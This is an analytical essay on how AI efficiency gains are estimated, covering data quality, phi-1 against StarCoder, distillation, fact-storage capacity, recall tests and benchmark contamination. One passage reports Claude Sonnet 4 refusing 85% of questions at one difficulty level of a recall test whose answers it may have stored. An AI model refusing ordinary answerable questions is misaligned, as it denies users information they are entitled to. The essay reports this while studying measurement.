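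Short-lived benchmarks make this harder to check. According to Epoch AI, before GPT-5 came out, models had already reached nearly full marks on most of the tests that GPT-3 could partly solve. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval. A rate for the whole period therefore often has to combine the early years of one benchmark with the later years of another. Ho and colleagues avoided this by using text prediction throughout, but a model can become much better at mathematics through reinforcement learning without predicting ordinary text any better. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b also uses a single test, MMLU, throughout. Its range of 40× to 4,000× is therefore a five-year total for that test, but not for arithmetic or programming.

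## Training data aimed at code, mathematics and textbook knowledge

A developer can improve a model's training text without using more compute. Filtering removes pages that teach the model little. Reweighting changes the mix, for example by adding code and cutting news. Developers also use existing models to write new text, called synthetic data, such as lessons and exercises.

With a fixed training budget, adding Python text leaves less room for everything else, so some scores rise much more than others and a few fall. The efficiency multiplier also depends on what the baseline's training text contained. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on an open model for writing code, tracks the model's scores in many programming languages during training. Over the last fifth of the run, scores rose only in languages with at least about a gigabyte of training text. Scores in rarer languages were nearly flat,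 which would inflate the multiplier for adding text in any of them.

### Web text from 2019 to 2025

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, separates the effect of better text from that of other improvements. The researchers chose a public training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newest, UltraFineWeb, is a heavily filtered selection from the wider web. They tested the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

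At 10^19 FLOP, switching to the newest text alone gave a 12× gain, and switching to the newest recipe alone gave 3.7×. Switching both gave about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year, well below the 44× that the two gains would give if they multiplied.

The choice of benchmarks affected the result for text. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers suggest that such material barely helps models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect that coding or problem-solving tests would have given very different multipliers. Their published gains combine all ten benchmarks, so they don't show which benchmark improved most.

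### phi-1 and StarCoder on HumanEval

Microsoft's phi-1 is a much more extreme case, because its developers wanted a small model that could write short Python functions and built the training text around that single skill. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (*Textbooks Are All You Need*, 2023) started with about 35 billion tokens of Python code and programming questions from the web. GPT-4 rated a small sample by its value to a beginner, and a classifier trained on those ratings selected about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

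The paper reports HumanEval scores for each stage with a model of 350 million weights.

| Training text | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered Python | 12.2% |
| Filtered Python | 17.7% |
| Filtered Python and synthetic textbooks | 20.1% |
| The same, then synthetic exercises | 45% |

The exercises account for about 25 of the 33 points, although they are by far the smallest dataset. The task in each one is to write a function from a description, which is also the format of HumanEval. The gain therefore shows how much training on the test task can raise a score.

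The full phi-1 has 1.3 billion weights. It saw about 50 billion tokens in its main run and up to 3 billion more when it trained on the exercises. At six operations per weight per token, this comes to

$$C_{\text{phi-1}} \approx 6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.35 \times 10^{10}) \approx 4.2 \times 10^{20}$$

StarCoder has 15.5 billion weights. It saw a trillion tokens, then another 35 billion of Python:

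$$C_{\text{StarCoder}} \approx 6 \times (1.55 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.035 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.6 \times 10^{22}$$

StarCoder used 230 times as much compute as phi-1 but scored 33.6% on HumanEval, compared with phi-1's 50.6%. Phi-1's compute-equivalent gain over StarCoder is therefore more than 230×.

Two other calculations would give figures that are too large. Gunasekar and colleagues list the size of phi-1's dataset as 7 billion tokens, which would give about 1,700×, but training repeated most of that data about eight times, and each pass uses compute. Comparing chip hours would give about 400×, because StarCoder's developers got fewer operations per second from the same type of chip.

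Part of the 230× comes from specialisation rather than better text. StarCoder's trillion training tokens cover more than 80 programming languages, and one pass through its Python files is only about 17 billion tokens. A model trained on ordinary Python alone would have been a fairer baseline. The bound also doesn't reflect the size of phi-1's lead. It is still 230× on MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, where phi-1 beat StarCoder by only 3 points instead of 17.

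### Problems unlike the exercises

Gunasekar and colleagues checked whether phi-1 had seen the HumanEval problems before. They measured how closely each problem's code matched code in the exercises and split the benchmark by that measure. They also removed the exercises that matched most closely and retrained phi-1. The table gives the results for their strictest definition of a match. StarCoder's results use a prompt that improved its score.

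| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 without the matching exercises | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match in the exercises | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

Removing the matching exercises did not lower phi-1's total score, and the model still scored 45.1% when 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises were removed. Copied answers therefore can't explain most of its result. But its whole lead over StarCoder comes from problems that resemble the exercises. Those problems also seem easier, since StarCoder did twice as well on them.

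On the other 93 problems, phi-1 scores about the same as StarCoder, which used 230 times the compute, so the implied gain is still roughly 230×. The estimate is imprecise because, with so few problems, luck could easily move the difference by 6 points. That corresponds to about a factor of three in compute, judging by how scores rise with compute among StarCoder's smaller relatives.

A second check gave a similar result. A separate team wrote 50 unusual problems without looking at the exercises, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score significantly higher, but a one-point difference on 50 problems is no evidence of a lead. GPT-4 may also have favoured code in the style of OpenAI's models, whose output phi-1 had learned from.

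HumanEval is a narrow test of programming, even within Python. CodeGen-Mono, another model with extra Python training, scored 29.3% on it, and StarCoderBase, the version of StarCoder before its extra Python training, scored 30.4%. But StarCoderBase scored about twice as high as CodeGen-Mono (23.8% against 11.7%) on DS-1000, which tests practical data-science work with common Python libraries. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledge that phi-1 also has less knowledge of specific libraries than larger models, and that grammatical errors in a request make it much less accurate.

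### The same model outside Python

Other researchers have translated HumanEval into many programming languages, so we can measure how far phi-1's gain extends across languages. The *Big Code Models Leaderboard*, a public table last updated in late 2023, has scores for phi-1 and for four sizes of StarCoderBase, which form a baseline family. Assuming each StarCoderBase model was trained on a trillion tokens, the four took about 16, 43, 100 and 220 times as much compute as phi-1.

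| Language | phi-1 | StarCoderBase, 1.1B | 3B | 7B | 15.5B | Gain of phi-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 51.2 | 15.2 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 30.4 | More than 220× |
| Swift | 10.1 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 15.1 | 16.7 | About 43× |
| JavaScript | 19.3 | 13.4 | 21.3 | 27.4 | 31.7 | 16× to 43× |
| C++ | 14.3 | 11.7 | 19.4 | 23.3 | 30.6 | 16× to 43× |
| Java | 10.8 | 14.2 | 19.3 | 24.4 | 28.5 | Less than 16× |
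| Rust | 4.5 | 10.2 | 16.3 | 22.6 | 24.5 | Less than 16× |
| Julia | 0.6 | 11.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 21.1 | Less than 16× |

Every row uses the same problems, and only the programming language of the answer changes. If straight lines through the StarCoderBase scores were extended below the smallest model, the gain would be about 8× for Java, 5× for Rust and 1× for Julia. The multiplier for one model on one set of problems therefore ranges from about 1× to more than 220×.

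All of these multipliers are probably too high because the training of the StarCoderBase models wasted compute. The smallest model saw about 900 tokens per weight instead of the recommended 20. The waste is greatest for the small models, which set the limits for the languages other than Python. A better baseline would therefore lower the multipliers for those languages the most and widen their gap with Python.

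phi-1's Python training carries over better to reading code than to writing it. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval-X*, gave models a short program and its input and asked for the output. phi-1 and its successor phi-1.5, whose only programming language in training was Python, answered between 16% and 26% correctly in other languages, compared with 25.6% in Python. Following a loop step by step is much the same task in any language, while writing a working function requires the exact syntax. It is also notable that 25.6% is only half of phi-1's HumanEval score. The exercises gave it practice in writing functions from descriptions, and that seems to have helped less with working out what a function does.

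In *CRUXEval-X*, phi-1 scored 11.8% in Python and 23.6% in Perl when working backwards from a program's output to its input. This gap is hard to explain by training data, because Python was the only programming language phi-1 was trained on. The form of the question or answer probably affected the scores.

### Extra Python training for a general code model

phi-1 differs from StarCoder in much more than its text. Meta's Code Llama models allow a cleaner comparison, because Meta released each size both as a general code model and as a version with further training on Python. The table below uses the leaderboard's scores and estimates the gain by interpolating between the general models, on the assumption that compute is proportional to size.

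| Language | 7B | 7B with extra Python | 13B | 34B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.0 | 40.5 | 35.1 | 45.1 | 3.1× |
| JavaScript | 31.8 | 36.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 1.5× |
| C++ | 27.2 | 30.3 | 35.8 | 41.4 | 1.3× |
| Java | 29.2 | 29.2 | 32.2 | 40.2 | 1× |
| Lua | 30.4 | 26.2 | 31.3 | 37.5 | Below 1× |

These gains are slightly overstated because they don't count the compute used for the extra training. They are also far smaller than phi-1's, and closer to what a developer can typically expect from adding ordinary text in the target subject. The pattern across languages is similar, with the largest gain in Python, a small gain in JavaScript and none in Java.

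Some of the differences between languages look like measurement errors. After the extra Python training, the 7B model's PHP score fell from 25.2% to 1.1%, while the 13B model's rose by 2 points and the 34B model's changed by less than 1. If the training had really made the 7B model forget PHP, the larger models' scores would be expected to fall too, so a technical fault in the 7B model's answers is more likely.

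StarCoder's own Python training, which took 3.5% more training time, raised the Python score by 3 points and the Swift score by 6. But Ruby fell from 17.3% to 1.2%, and Racket from 11.8% to almost zero. The StarCoder researchers said they could only speculate about why training on Python should help in other languages. The R score also rose by 5 points, but this may only have been a recovery from a score that was low by chance. The larger StarCoderBase had been doing worse in R than the 7B version, and the researchers found that R scores varied between checkpoints late in training because the model made small mistakes on different problems each time.

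### Later phi models

Microsoft's next model, phi-1.5, applied the textbook method to common sense and general knowledge. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), it has 1.3 billion weights and roughly matched models with 7 to 13 billion on most of one group of general benchmarks. On coding, it beat a Llama model with 65 billion. Its advantage in size alone was therefore 5 to 10 times on the general benchmarks and more than 50 times on code.

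The researchers also trained a version on filtered web text without any synthetic data. It beat every existing model of similar size on the general benchmarks, including one trained on all of a web collection of which this version used only 15%. But it solved fewer than 3% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Filtering evidently selected text that helped with general questions but contained little practice in multi-step arithmetic. Adding web text to the synthetic data improved the reasoning scores further, so the synthetic textbooks had not covered everything those tests required.

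More recent phi models learn from reasoning models. The Decoder reports that Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion weights, was trained on chains of thought from OpenAI's o3-mini. Microsoft then combined it with an image model to make Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B. Techzine's *Microsoft introduces open-source multimodal Phi-4 reasoning model* puts the combined model's score on a visual mathematics benchmark 17% above that of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model's abilities are still uneven. In an announcement quoted by VentureBeat, Microsoft claims that it excels at scientific and mathematical reasoning and at using a computer, but calls it only competitive with models of similar size on general image tasks.

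### The compute of the teacher

phi-1's multiplier of 230× leaves out the models that produced its training text. GPT-3.5 wrote almost 1.2 billion tokens, and generating a token takes about two operations per weight. If GPT-3.5 has 175 billion weights, as Gunasekar and colleagues list it, the writing took

$$2 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.18 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4.1 \times 10^{20}$$

That is as much compute as the whole of phi-1's training. Including it would halve the multiplier, to about 115×.

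Training GPT-3.5 also took compute. OpenAI has not disclosed how much, but GPT-3, which has the same number of weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, took about 3×10^23 FLOP, three times as much as StarCoder. If all the compute used to train such a teacher were counted toward phi-1, phi-1's multiplier would be below 1×.

For a company that already has access to a strong model, 115× is a reasonable figure, because the company pays only for the text. The last figure is the right one for estimating how much compute the world would have needed to reach phi-1's ability without a larger model. A forecaster who compounds such gains has to assume that a better teacher will be available each time.

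The same problem affects distillation in general. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. As with Nvidia's Minitron, only a developer who already has the teacher can get this gain of more than 30×. VentureBeat reports that Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B used about 200 billion tokens of training data, a fifth of what its competitors used. That count excludes the data that Microsoft and other developers had already used to train the language model and the image model inside it. GPT-4o and o4-mini also rewrote faulty image captions for the new data.

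Multipliers also leave out the compute developers spend choosing the data. Developers commonly train many small models on candidate texts and keep the texts that raise benchmark scores. UltraFineWeb's filter, for instance, is a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model's performance. If developers choose text by its effect on certain benchmarks, the gain on those benchmarks will overstate the gain on tasks they did not check. Gunasekar and colleagues made a smaller choice of this sort when they saved phi-1 at six points during its training on the exercises and kept the best version.

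### How much of the total progress is data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training text explains a large share of what researchers call algorithmic progress. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. He thinks the main reason is that Alibaba prepared Qwen3 for such tests by training it on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages.

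If Millidge is right, we should expect efficiency estimates to differ between benchmarks, because developers buy and write text for the abilities they measure. He guesses that Llama 2 would still beat newer models on knowledge of obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody seems to have tested this, and he says his case rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. He does cite the revenue of two companies that supply training data, Scale AI and Surge AI, which each took in around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell.

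Millidge also proposed a test: train old and new designs on old and new text with the same compute. The experiment with text from 2019 to 2025 does this at a small scale, and it found a larger gain from newer text than from newer designs, which supports him. However, it covers only pre-training, and most of its text collections were selected from the same web scrape. It includes none of the synthetic or expert-written text that Millidge considers so important. The researchers also think careful filtering matters less for larger models, which have more capacity for mediocre text.

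Better data may not fully explain the overall efficiency gains. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that all improvements together, including post-training, cut the compute needed for a given ability by about 10× a year, with a plausible range of 2× to 50×. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The text in the small-scale experiment improved efficiency by only 1.51× a year. Distillation and synthetic data could add a great deal, but Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude models that used them and still found very fast progress. But he also observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than designs that help only at larger scale.

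Training on mathematics practice questions does little to improve text prediction, so the data progress Millidge describes can't account for much of the 3× yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. It could account for far more of the gains on exam-style benchmarks. The distinction between data progress and algorithmic progress is also partly a matter of definition, because producing good synthetic text takes a good algorithm.

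Published model families rarely settle the question, because they differ in both respects. In one informal comparison, DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 needed about a tenth as much compute to reach a given HellaSwag score as two open families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. None of the three used synthetic data. Gopher's training text included about 2.1 terabytes of books, compared with about 0.1 terabytes in the Pile, which the other two used. Books may be especially useful for HellaSwag, which tests how well a model predicts the way a passage continues. But DeepMind may also have tuned its training better, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

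## Why factual knowledge gains less than instruction following

InstructGPT's training raised human preference ratings more than a 130-fold increase in compute would have, but it did not improve results on many standard tests. The usual explanation is that pre-training leaves a model almost able to follow instructions, so a little further training is enough. But a model can reliably state a fact, such as the year a museum opened, only if the training text contained it and the weights have stored it.

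### Counting stored facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They trained models on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. Because the details were random, a model could not work out someone's university from anything else.

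They counted knowledge in bits. A choice between two equally likely values takes one bit, and a choice among $k$ values takes $\log_2 k$ bits. There were 300 universities, so one person's university takes 8.2 bits. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, one person takes

$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

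without the name. The count gives credit for partial knowledge. If a model assigns the right university a probability of one in four, it is 2 bits short of certainty and gets 6.2 of the 8.2 bits. If it spreads its guesses evenly over all 300, it gets none.

The models had between 1 million and 500 million weights. When each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, the best models stored 2 to 2.3 bits per weight. The shape of the network made little difference. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and then tested them on the other half. The models could use most of what they had stored. This required biographies with varied wording, because a model that sees only one version of each biography can recite it but can hardly answer questions about it.

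The table applies these results to a model with a billion weights, twice the size of the largest in the experiments.

| Training conditions | Bits per weight | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact occurs 1,000 times | 2 | 42 million |
| The same, with each weight then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 15 million |
| Each fact occurs 100 times | 1 | 21 million |
| The same, but seven-eighths of the text is about other random people | 0.05 | 1 million |
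| The same, with a marker at the start of each useful biography | 0.5 | 11 million |

Suppose a test covers 84 million people. The billion-weight model could answer at most half the questions. Storing the other half too would take twice as many weights, and showing the model each fact as often as before would take twice as much text, so the training compute would rise fourfold. A few thousand sample conversations could not supply the missing 42 million biographies.

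Later measurements found a similar capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per weight using random data, so its figure covers anything a model can memorise, not just facts it can use in an answer. Post-training can store new information too. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per weight for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. Post-training therefore adds few facts mainly because there are few in its data.

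### Rare facts in ordinary training text

Real models probably fall well short of this capacity. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Yet much larger models still get obscure facts wrong. The fourth row of the table may explain this, since most facts on the web are rare and surrounded by unrelated text.

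In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. In three of four model families, models with ten times as many weights scored 22 to 24 points higher out of 100. Scores were about 8 points higher on topics with ten times as many publications. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores among 16 models.

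*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether facts have to be in the training text, by comparing models trained on ordinary text with models trained on an anonymised version. On LAMA, a test of simple facts, a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 34.7% after training on the ordinary text and 3.9% after training on the anonymised version.

These results don't rule out efficiency gains on facts. A developer who filters out useless pages, or marks the useful ones, could get a model to learn many more facts with the same compute. But these gains would come from better pre-training, which instruction tuning can't replace.

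### Following instructions after a thousand examples

*LIMA* (2023) makes the best-known case that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. The researchers trained Meta's LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and replies, some taken from question-and-answer forums and others written by hand. The prompts were varied, but the replies all had the style of a helpful assistant. According to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), human judges rated the model's replies as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

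LIMA's thousand training replies contain few facts, so the model must have relied on its earlier training. But human preference is a poor measure of ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that training open models on the output of stronger commercial ones improved their style and adherence to instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing the difference. Style may therefore account for some of LIMA's 43% and some of InstructGPT's multiplier on human preference.

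The result for problem solving has held up less well than the one for facts. In the distillation experiments by Boizard and colleagues, small student models gained 15 to 20 points on open-ended mathematics by learning from a larger model's reasoning. A student model can reuse the steps of a written solution on other problems, but it learns only one fact from a reply that gives a museum's opening year.

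Researchers still disagree about how far the superficial alignment hypothesis holds. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters cite different kinds of evidence, such as small training sets, small changes to the weights and clever prompts. It also notes that nobody had properly defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) notes that achieving some alignment by superficial methods doesn't show how much of alignment is superficial. The evidence for the hypothesis is good for tone and format, but much weaker for skills such as mathematics.

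### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce

Post-training could also draw out facts that models store but fail to state. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that there are many such facts. It tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and distinguished between storing a fact and recalling it. The strongest models had stored over 95% of the facts. Their failures were mostly on rare facts and on questions that reverse the usual direction, such as asking for a person when the text normally starts with the person's name.

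Reasoning seems to help models recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), it made every model more likely to get at least one of several attempts right on every dataset, and weaker models benefited more. However, a user who gets only one answer may not see the right one.

Reasoning usually improves factual recall only slightly when each model answers once. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, ranging from well-known places to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. In 30 comparisons, reasoning raised the score by an average of 2.3 points. Among open models, a tenfold increase in the number of weights corresponded to a gain of 15.9 points, so the average gain from reasoning was equivalent to having 1.4 times as many weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro was an exception, gaining 17.3 points, equivalent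 to about 12 times as many weights. The benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions.

The studies are compatible if strong models have stored most well-documented facts but not the obscure ones. Reasoning can then help models recall the well-documented facts, while learning the obscure ones requires more training on text that contains them or a larger model.

Post-training can also make a model refuse questions whose answers it has stored. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Li's test. At one of the harder levels, it refused to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model. The gap in scores corresponds to a 22-fold difference in the number of weights, although Sonnet 4 may have stored just as many facts.

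### Larger models for facts, more text for code

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether the best balance between model size and amount of training text depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion weights at nine levels of compute, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP. At each level, they looked for the model size with the lowest error on knowledge questions and on code.

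Developers usually balance a model's size against the amount of training text according to how well the model predicts general text. Models did best on knowledge questions when they were larger and trained on less text than this balance, and best on code when they were smaller and trained on more. Roberts and colleagues found this difference in all the benchmarks they used to form the hypothesis, and again in a separate set they had held back to check it.

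The data mix explains part of the difference. About 58% of the training text was rich in facts and 20% contained code, so the models had more facts to store. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85%, and the share of code from 11% to over 80%. More text of either kind shifted the best balance for that skill towards a larger model. But when the shares were equal, knowledge still needed a larger model than code, and the best sizes matched only when code was about 2.1 times as common as factual text.

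Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. A programming rule applies to many programs, but knowing one museum's opening year doesn't help predict another's. However, they had the resources to vary the data mix only at their lowest level of compute, and they used code to stand for reasoning in general.

The biography experiments suggest the same thing. A model trained on each fact 100 times needs twice as many weights to store the same facts as one trained on each fact 1,000 times, but only a tenth of the text. It therefore needs a fifth of the training compute.

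This affects efficiency estimates because developers now train small models on very large amounts of text. On MMLU, Llama 3-8B nearly matches Llama 2-70B, which took similar compute to train. But Li's results imply that a model with about a ninth of the weights would score roughly 15 points lower on obscure facts. If that holds for this pair, the efficiency gain on recall is below 1×.

### Recall tests and multiple-choice tests

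MMLU may miss such a loss because it doesn't require a model to produce the answer. Choosing one of four options takes at most 2 bits of information, whereas Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9. Recall tests such as SimpleQA and TriviaQA require a short answer, usually a name, date or number, and offer no options. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also excludes yes-or-no questions, which a model can answer by guessing, and uses only facts that appear in Wikipedia. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA with wrong answers corrected and repetition removed.

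*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) shows how much the test format can affect scores. Some small models could name almost no book authors or company founders, but when given the right name and a random one, they assigned the right one a higher probability at least half of the time. Guessing would be right half of the time, so this is weak evidence of knowledge in the lowest-scoring models.

A model can also reason its way to some answers on MMLU. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) explains that this saves storage because a model needs to store only one fact if several answers follow from it. For example, a model can use one chemical law to answer many exam questions, but it has to store the year a museum opened because it can't derive that from a law.

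Recall scores still depend heavily on model size. Li's fit to open models gives scores of about 24% at 1 billion weights, 40% at 10 billion, 56% at 100 billion and 72% at 1 trillion. Among commercial models, GPT-4o mini scored 55.4%, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. GPT-5.1 scored 68.7%, almost the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than two years earlier.

Recall improves so much with ordinary scaling that a gain of a few points is equivalent to only a small increase in compute. Allen-Zhu and Li cite scores of 48.9% and 63.6% on a world-knowledge benchmark for Llama models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by 14.7 points. At that rate, a technique that adds 5 points would be equivalent to only a 2.2-fold increase in compute.

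Li also estimated how scores changed over time for open models of the same size. The table converts the monthly changes to yearly ones.

| Test | Form of the answer | Models | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Free answer | 93 | +1 point |
| SimpleQA | Free answer | 10 | +0.4 points |
| MMLU | Options | 30 | +7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Options | 25 | +10 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Options | 30 | +24 points |

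Scores hardly changed on the recall tests but rose on all the multiple-choice tests. Format can't explain all of the differences, because scores rose more than three times as fast on GPQA Diamond as on MMLU, and both are multiple-choice. Reasoning is a likely cause, since GPQA Diamond requires more of it.

These gains are for a fixed number of weights. At fixed compute they are probably smaller, because newer models of a given size have usually been trained on more text. The table is therefore compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found little change on MMLU-Pro and GPQA at fixed compute, in evaluations done mostly without written reasoning.

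The flat trend for recall is uncertain. In a slightly larger sample of 100 models, the 95% confidence interval for Li's questions runs from a loss of 0.5 points a year to a gain of 4, which would be equivalent to a 1.8-fold increase in weights each year. Li also dropped questions that a larger reference model got wrong and a smaller one got right, which ties the score to model size by design. SimpleQA doesn't have this problem, but its estimate comes from only ten models.

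*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, an independent check, found that an earlier version of the scoring did not match its description, and Li then revised it. One reader of the check doubted that training on very obscure facts is worth the money. If developers agree, recall scores may be flat partly because developers have not tried to raise them.

### Looking facts up

A model with a search tool doesn't need to store every fact. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave small models a passage that contained the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, this multiplied the smallest model's accuracy by 2.4 and the largest's by 1.9. On SQuAD, the factors were 4.4 and 2.6. *NanoKnow* supplied the right passage, so a real search engine, which sometimes returns the wrong page, would help less.

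Retrieval removes the storage limit for the whole system but adds no facts to the model's weights. An efficiency multiplier measured with search on therefore applies only when the model can search, and only to questions whose answers it can find.

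## Test questions and test formats in the training data

A model's benchmark score can rise without the model becoming more capable in general if its training data includes the test questions themselves (contamination) or similar questions (training on the test task). Developers usually try to avoid contamination, but they often train on the test task deliberately, for instance by mixing exam-style questions with web text.

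### How extra points become a false multiplier

Suppose an improvement really raises a score by $G$ points, and leaked questions or practice add another $E$ points. With a slope of $b$, the measured multiplier is

$$10^{(G+E)/b} = 10^{G/b} \times 10^{E/b}$$

If test questions or formats in the training data add $E$ points to a model's score, the estimated efficiency gain is the true gain multiplied by $10^{E/b}$, where $b$ is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. For example, if one question in ten has leaked, and a model answers 90% of those correctly instead of 40%, its total score rises by 5 points. This doubles the estimated gain when $b$ is 17 and multiplies it by 46 when $b$ is 3.

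Testing a model on new questions removes the points it gained from leaked test questions, but not those it gained from practice with the test format, because a model that has learned to handle four lettered options can also do so on new questions. To correct for practice, researchers have to give the baseline models the same practice.

### Older and newer models after equal practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 base models, which had between 70 million and 70 billion weights and no separate instruction tuning. They fitted each benchmark score $A$ with the equation

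$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $r$ is the guessing rate, $c_e$ is the logarithm of the compute at which models start to score above it, and $\alpha$ is the slope after that. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. They chose that date because developers' reports began in late 2023 to mention instruction data in pre-training, or training text selected for its effect on benchmark scores.

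The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. For Llama 2-7B, three passes through the multiple-choice questions add less than a twenty-thousandth of the original training compute.

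After this practice, newer and older models differed by about half a point on both benchmarks, which is indistinguishable from zero. Many of the older models had risen from the guessing rate to well above it. The newer models had gained comparatively little, which suggests that their training had already included similar practice.

Several checks support this reading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice to only some copies of the older models, and those copies led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning the newer models at the best of five learning rates didn't restore their lead on MMLU. The pattern was similar when the researchers split the models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9.2 points on MMLU, and equal practice removed that lead too.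 The results also held for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, whose lead on MMLU fell from 6.3 points to 0.1.

### What 7.3 points are worth in compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report the lead in points and don't publish the slope, but their other results allow a rough reconstruction. The 7.3 points are 15.3% of the distance between the best and worst models on MMLU, so that distance is about 48 points. The older models start to beat guessing at 1.3×10^22 FLOP. The largest of them, Llama 2-70B, took 8.4×10^23 FLOP, which is 1.8 powers of ten more. If it scored about 45 points above the guessing rate, the slope is about 25 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the multiplier is

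$$10^{7.3/25} \approx 2.0$$

A slope of 20 would give 2.3×, and a slope of 30 would give 1.8×. For GSM8K, the same method gives 2.5× to 3.5×, depending on whether Llama 2-70B scored near the top of the whole range or closer to 55%. The lead in points is more than twice the lead on MMLU, but GSM8K scores also rise faster with compute.

The two groups of models are about 11 months apart on average. An estimate of algorithmic progress from these MMLU scores would therefore be a little over 2× a year, within the range of 2× to 5× that Epoch AI found when it compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. With equal practice, the estimate falls to about 1×, which means no gain. A small real gain is still possible, but the standard error of 0.9 points makes anything much above 1.3× unlikely.

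The GSM8K result leaves more room. The standard error there is 3.2 points, so the data can't rule out a modest real gain.

### Why small new models look most efficient

Practice also changes the compute at which models start to beat guessing. Without practice, the older models did so on MMLU at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at 5.6×10^20 FLOP, the scale of Pythia 410M. (The Pythia models' training text contained little that resembled these tests.)

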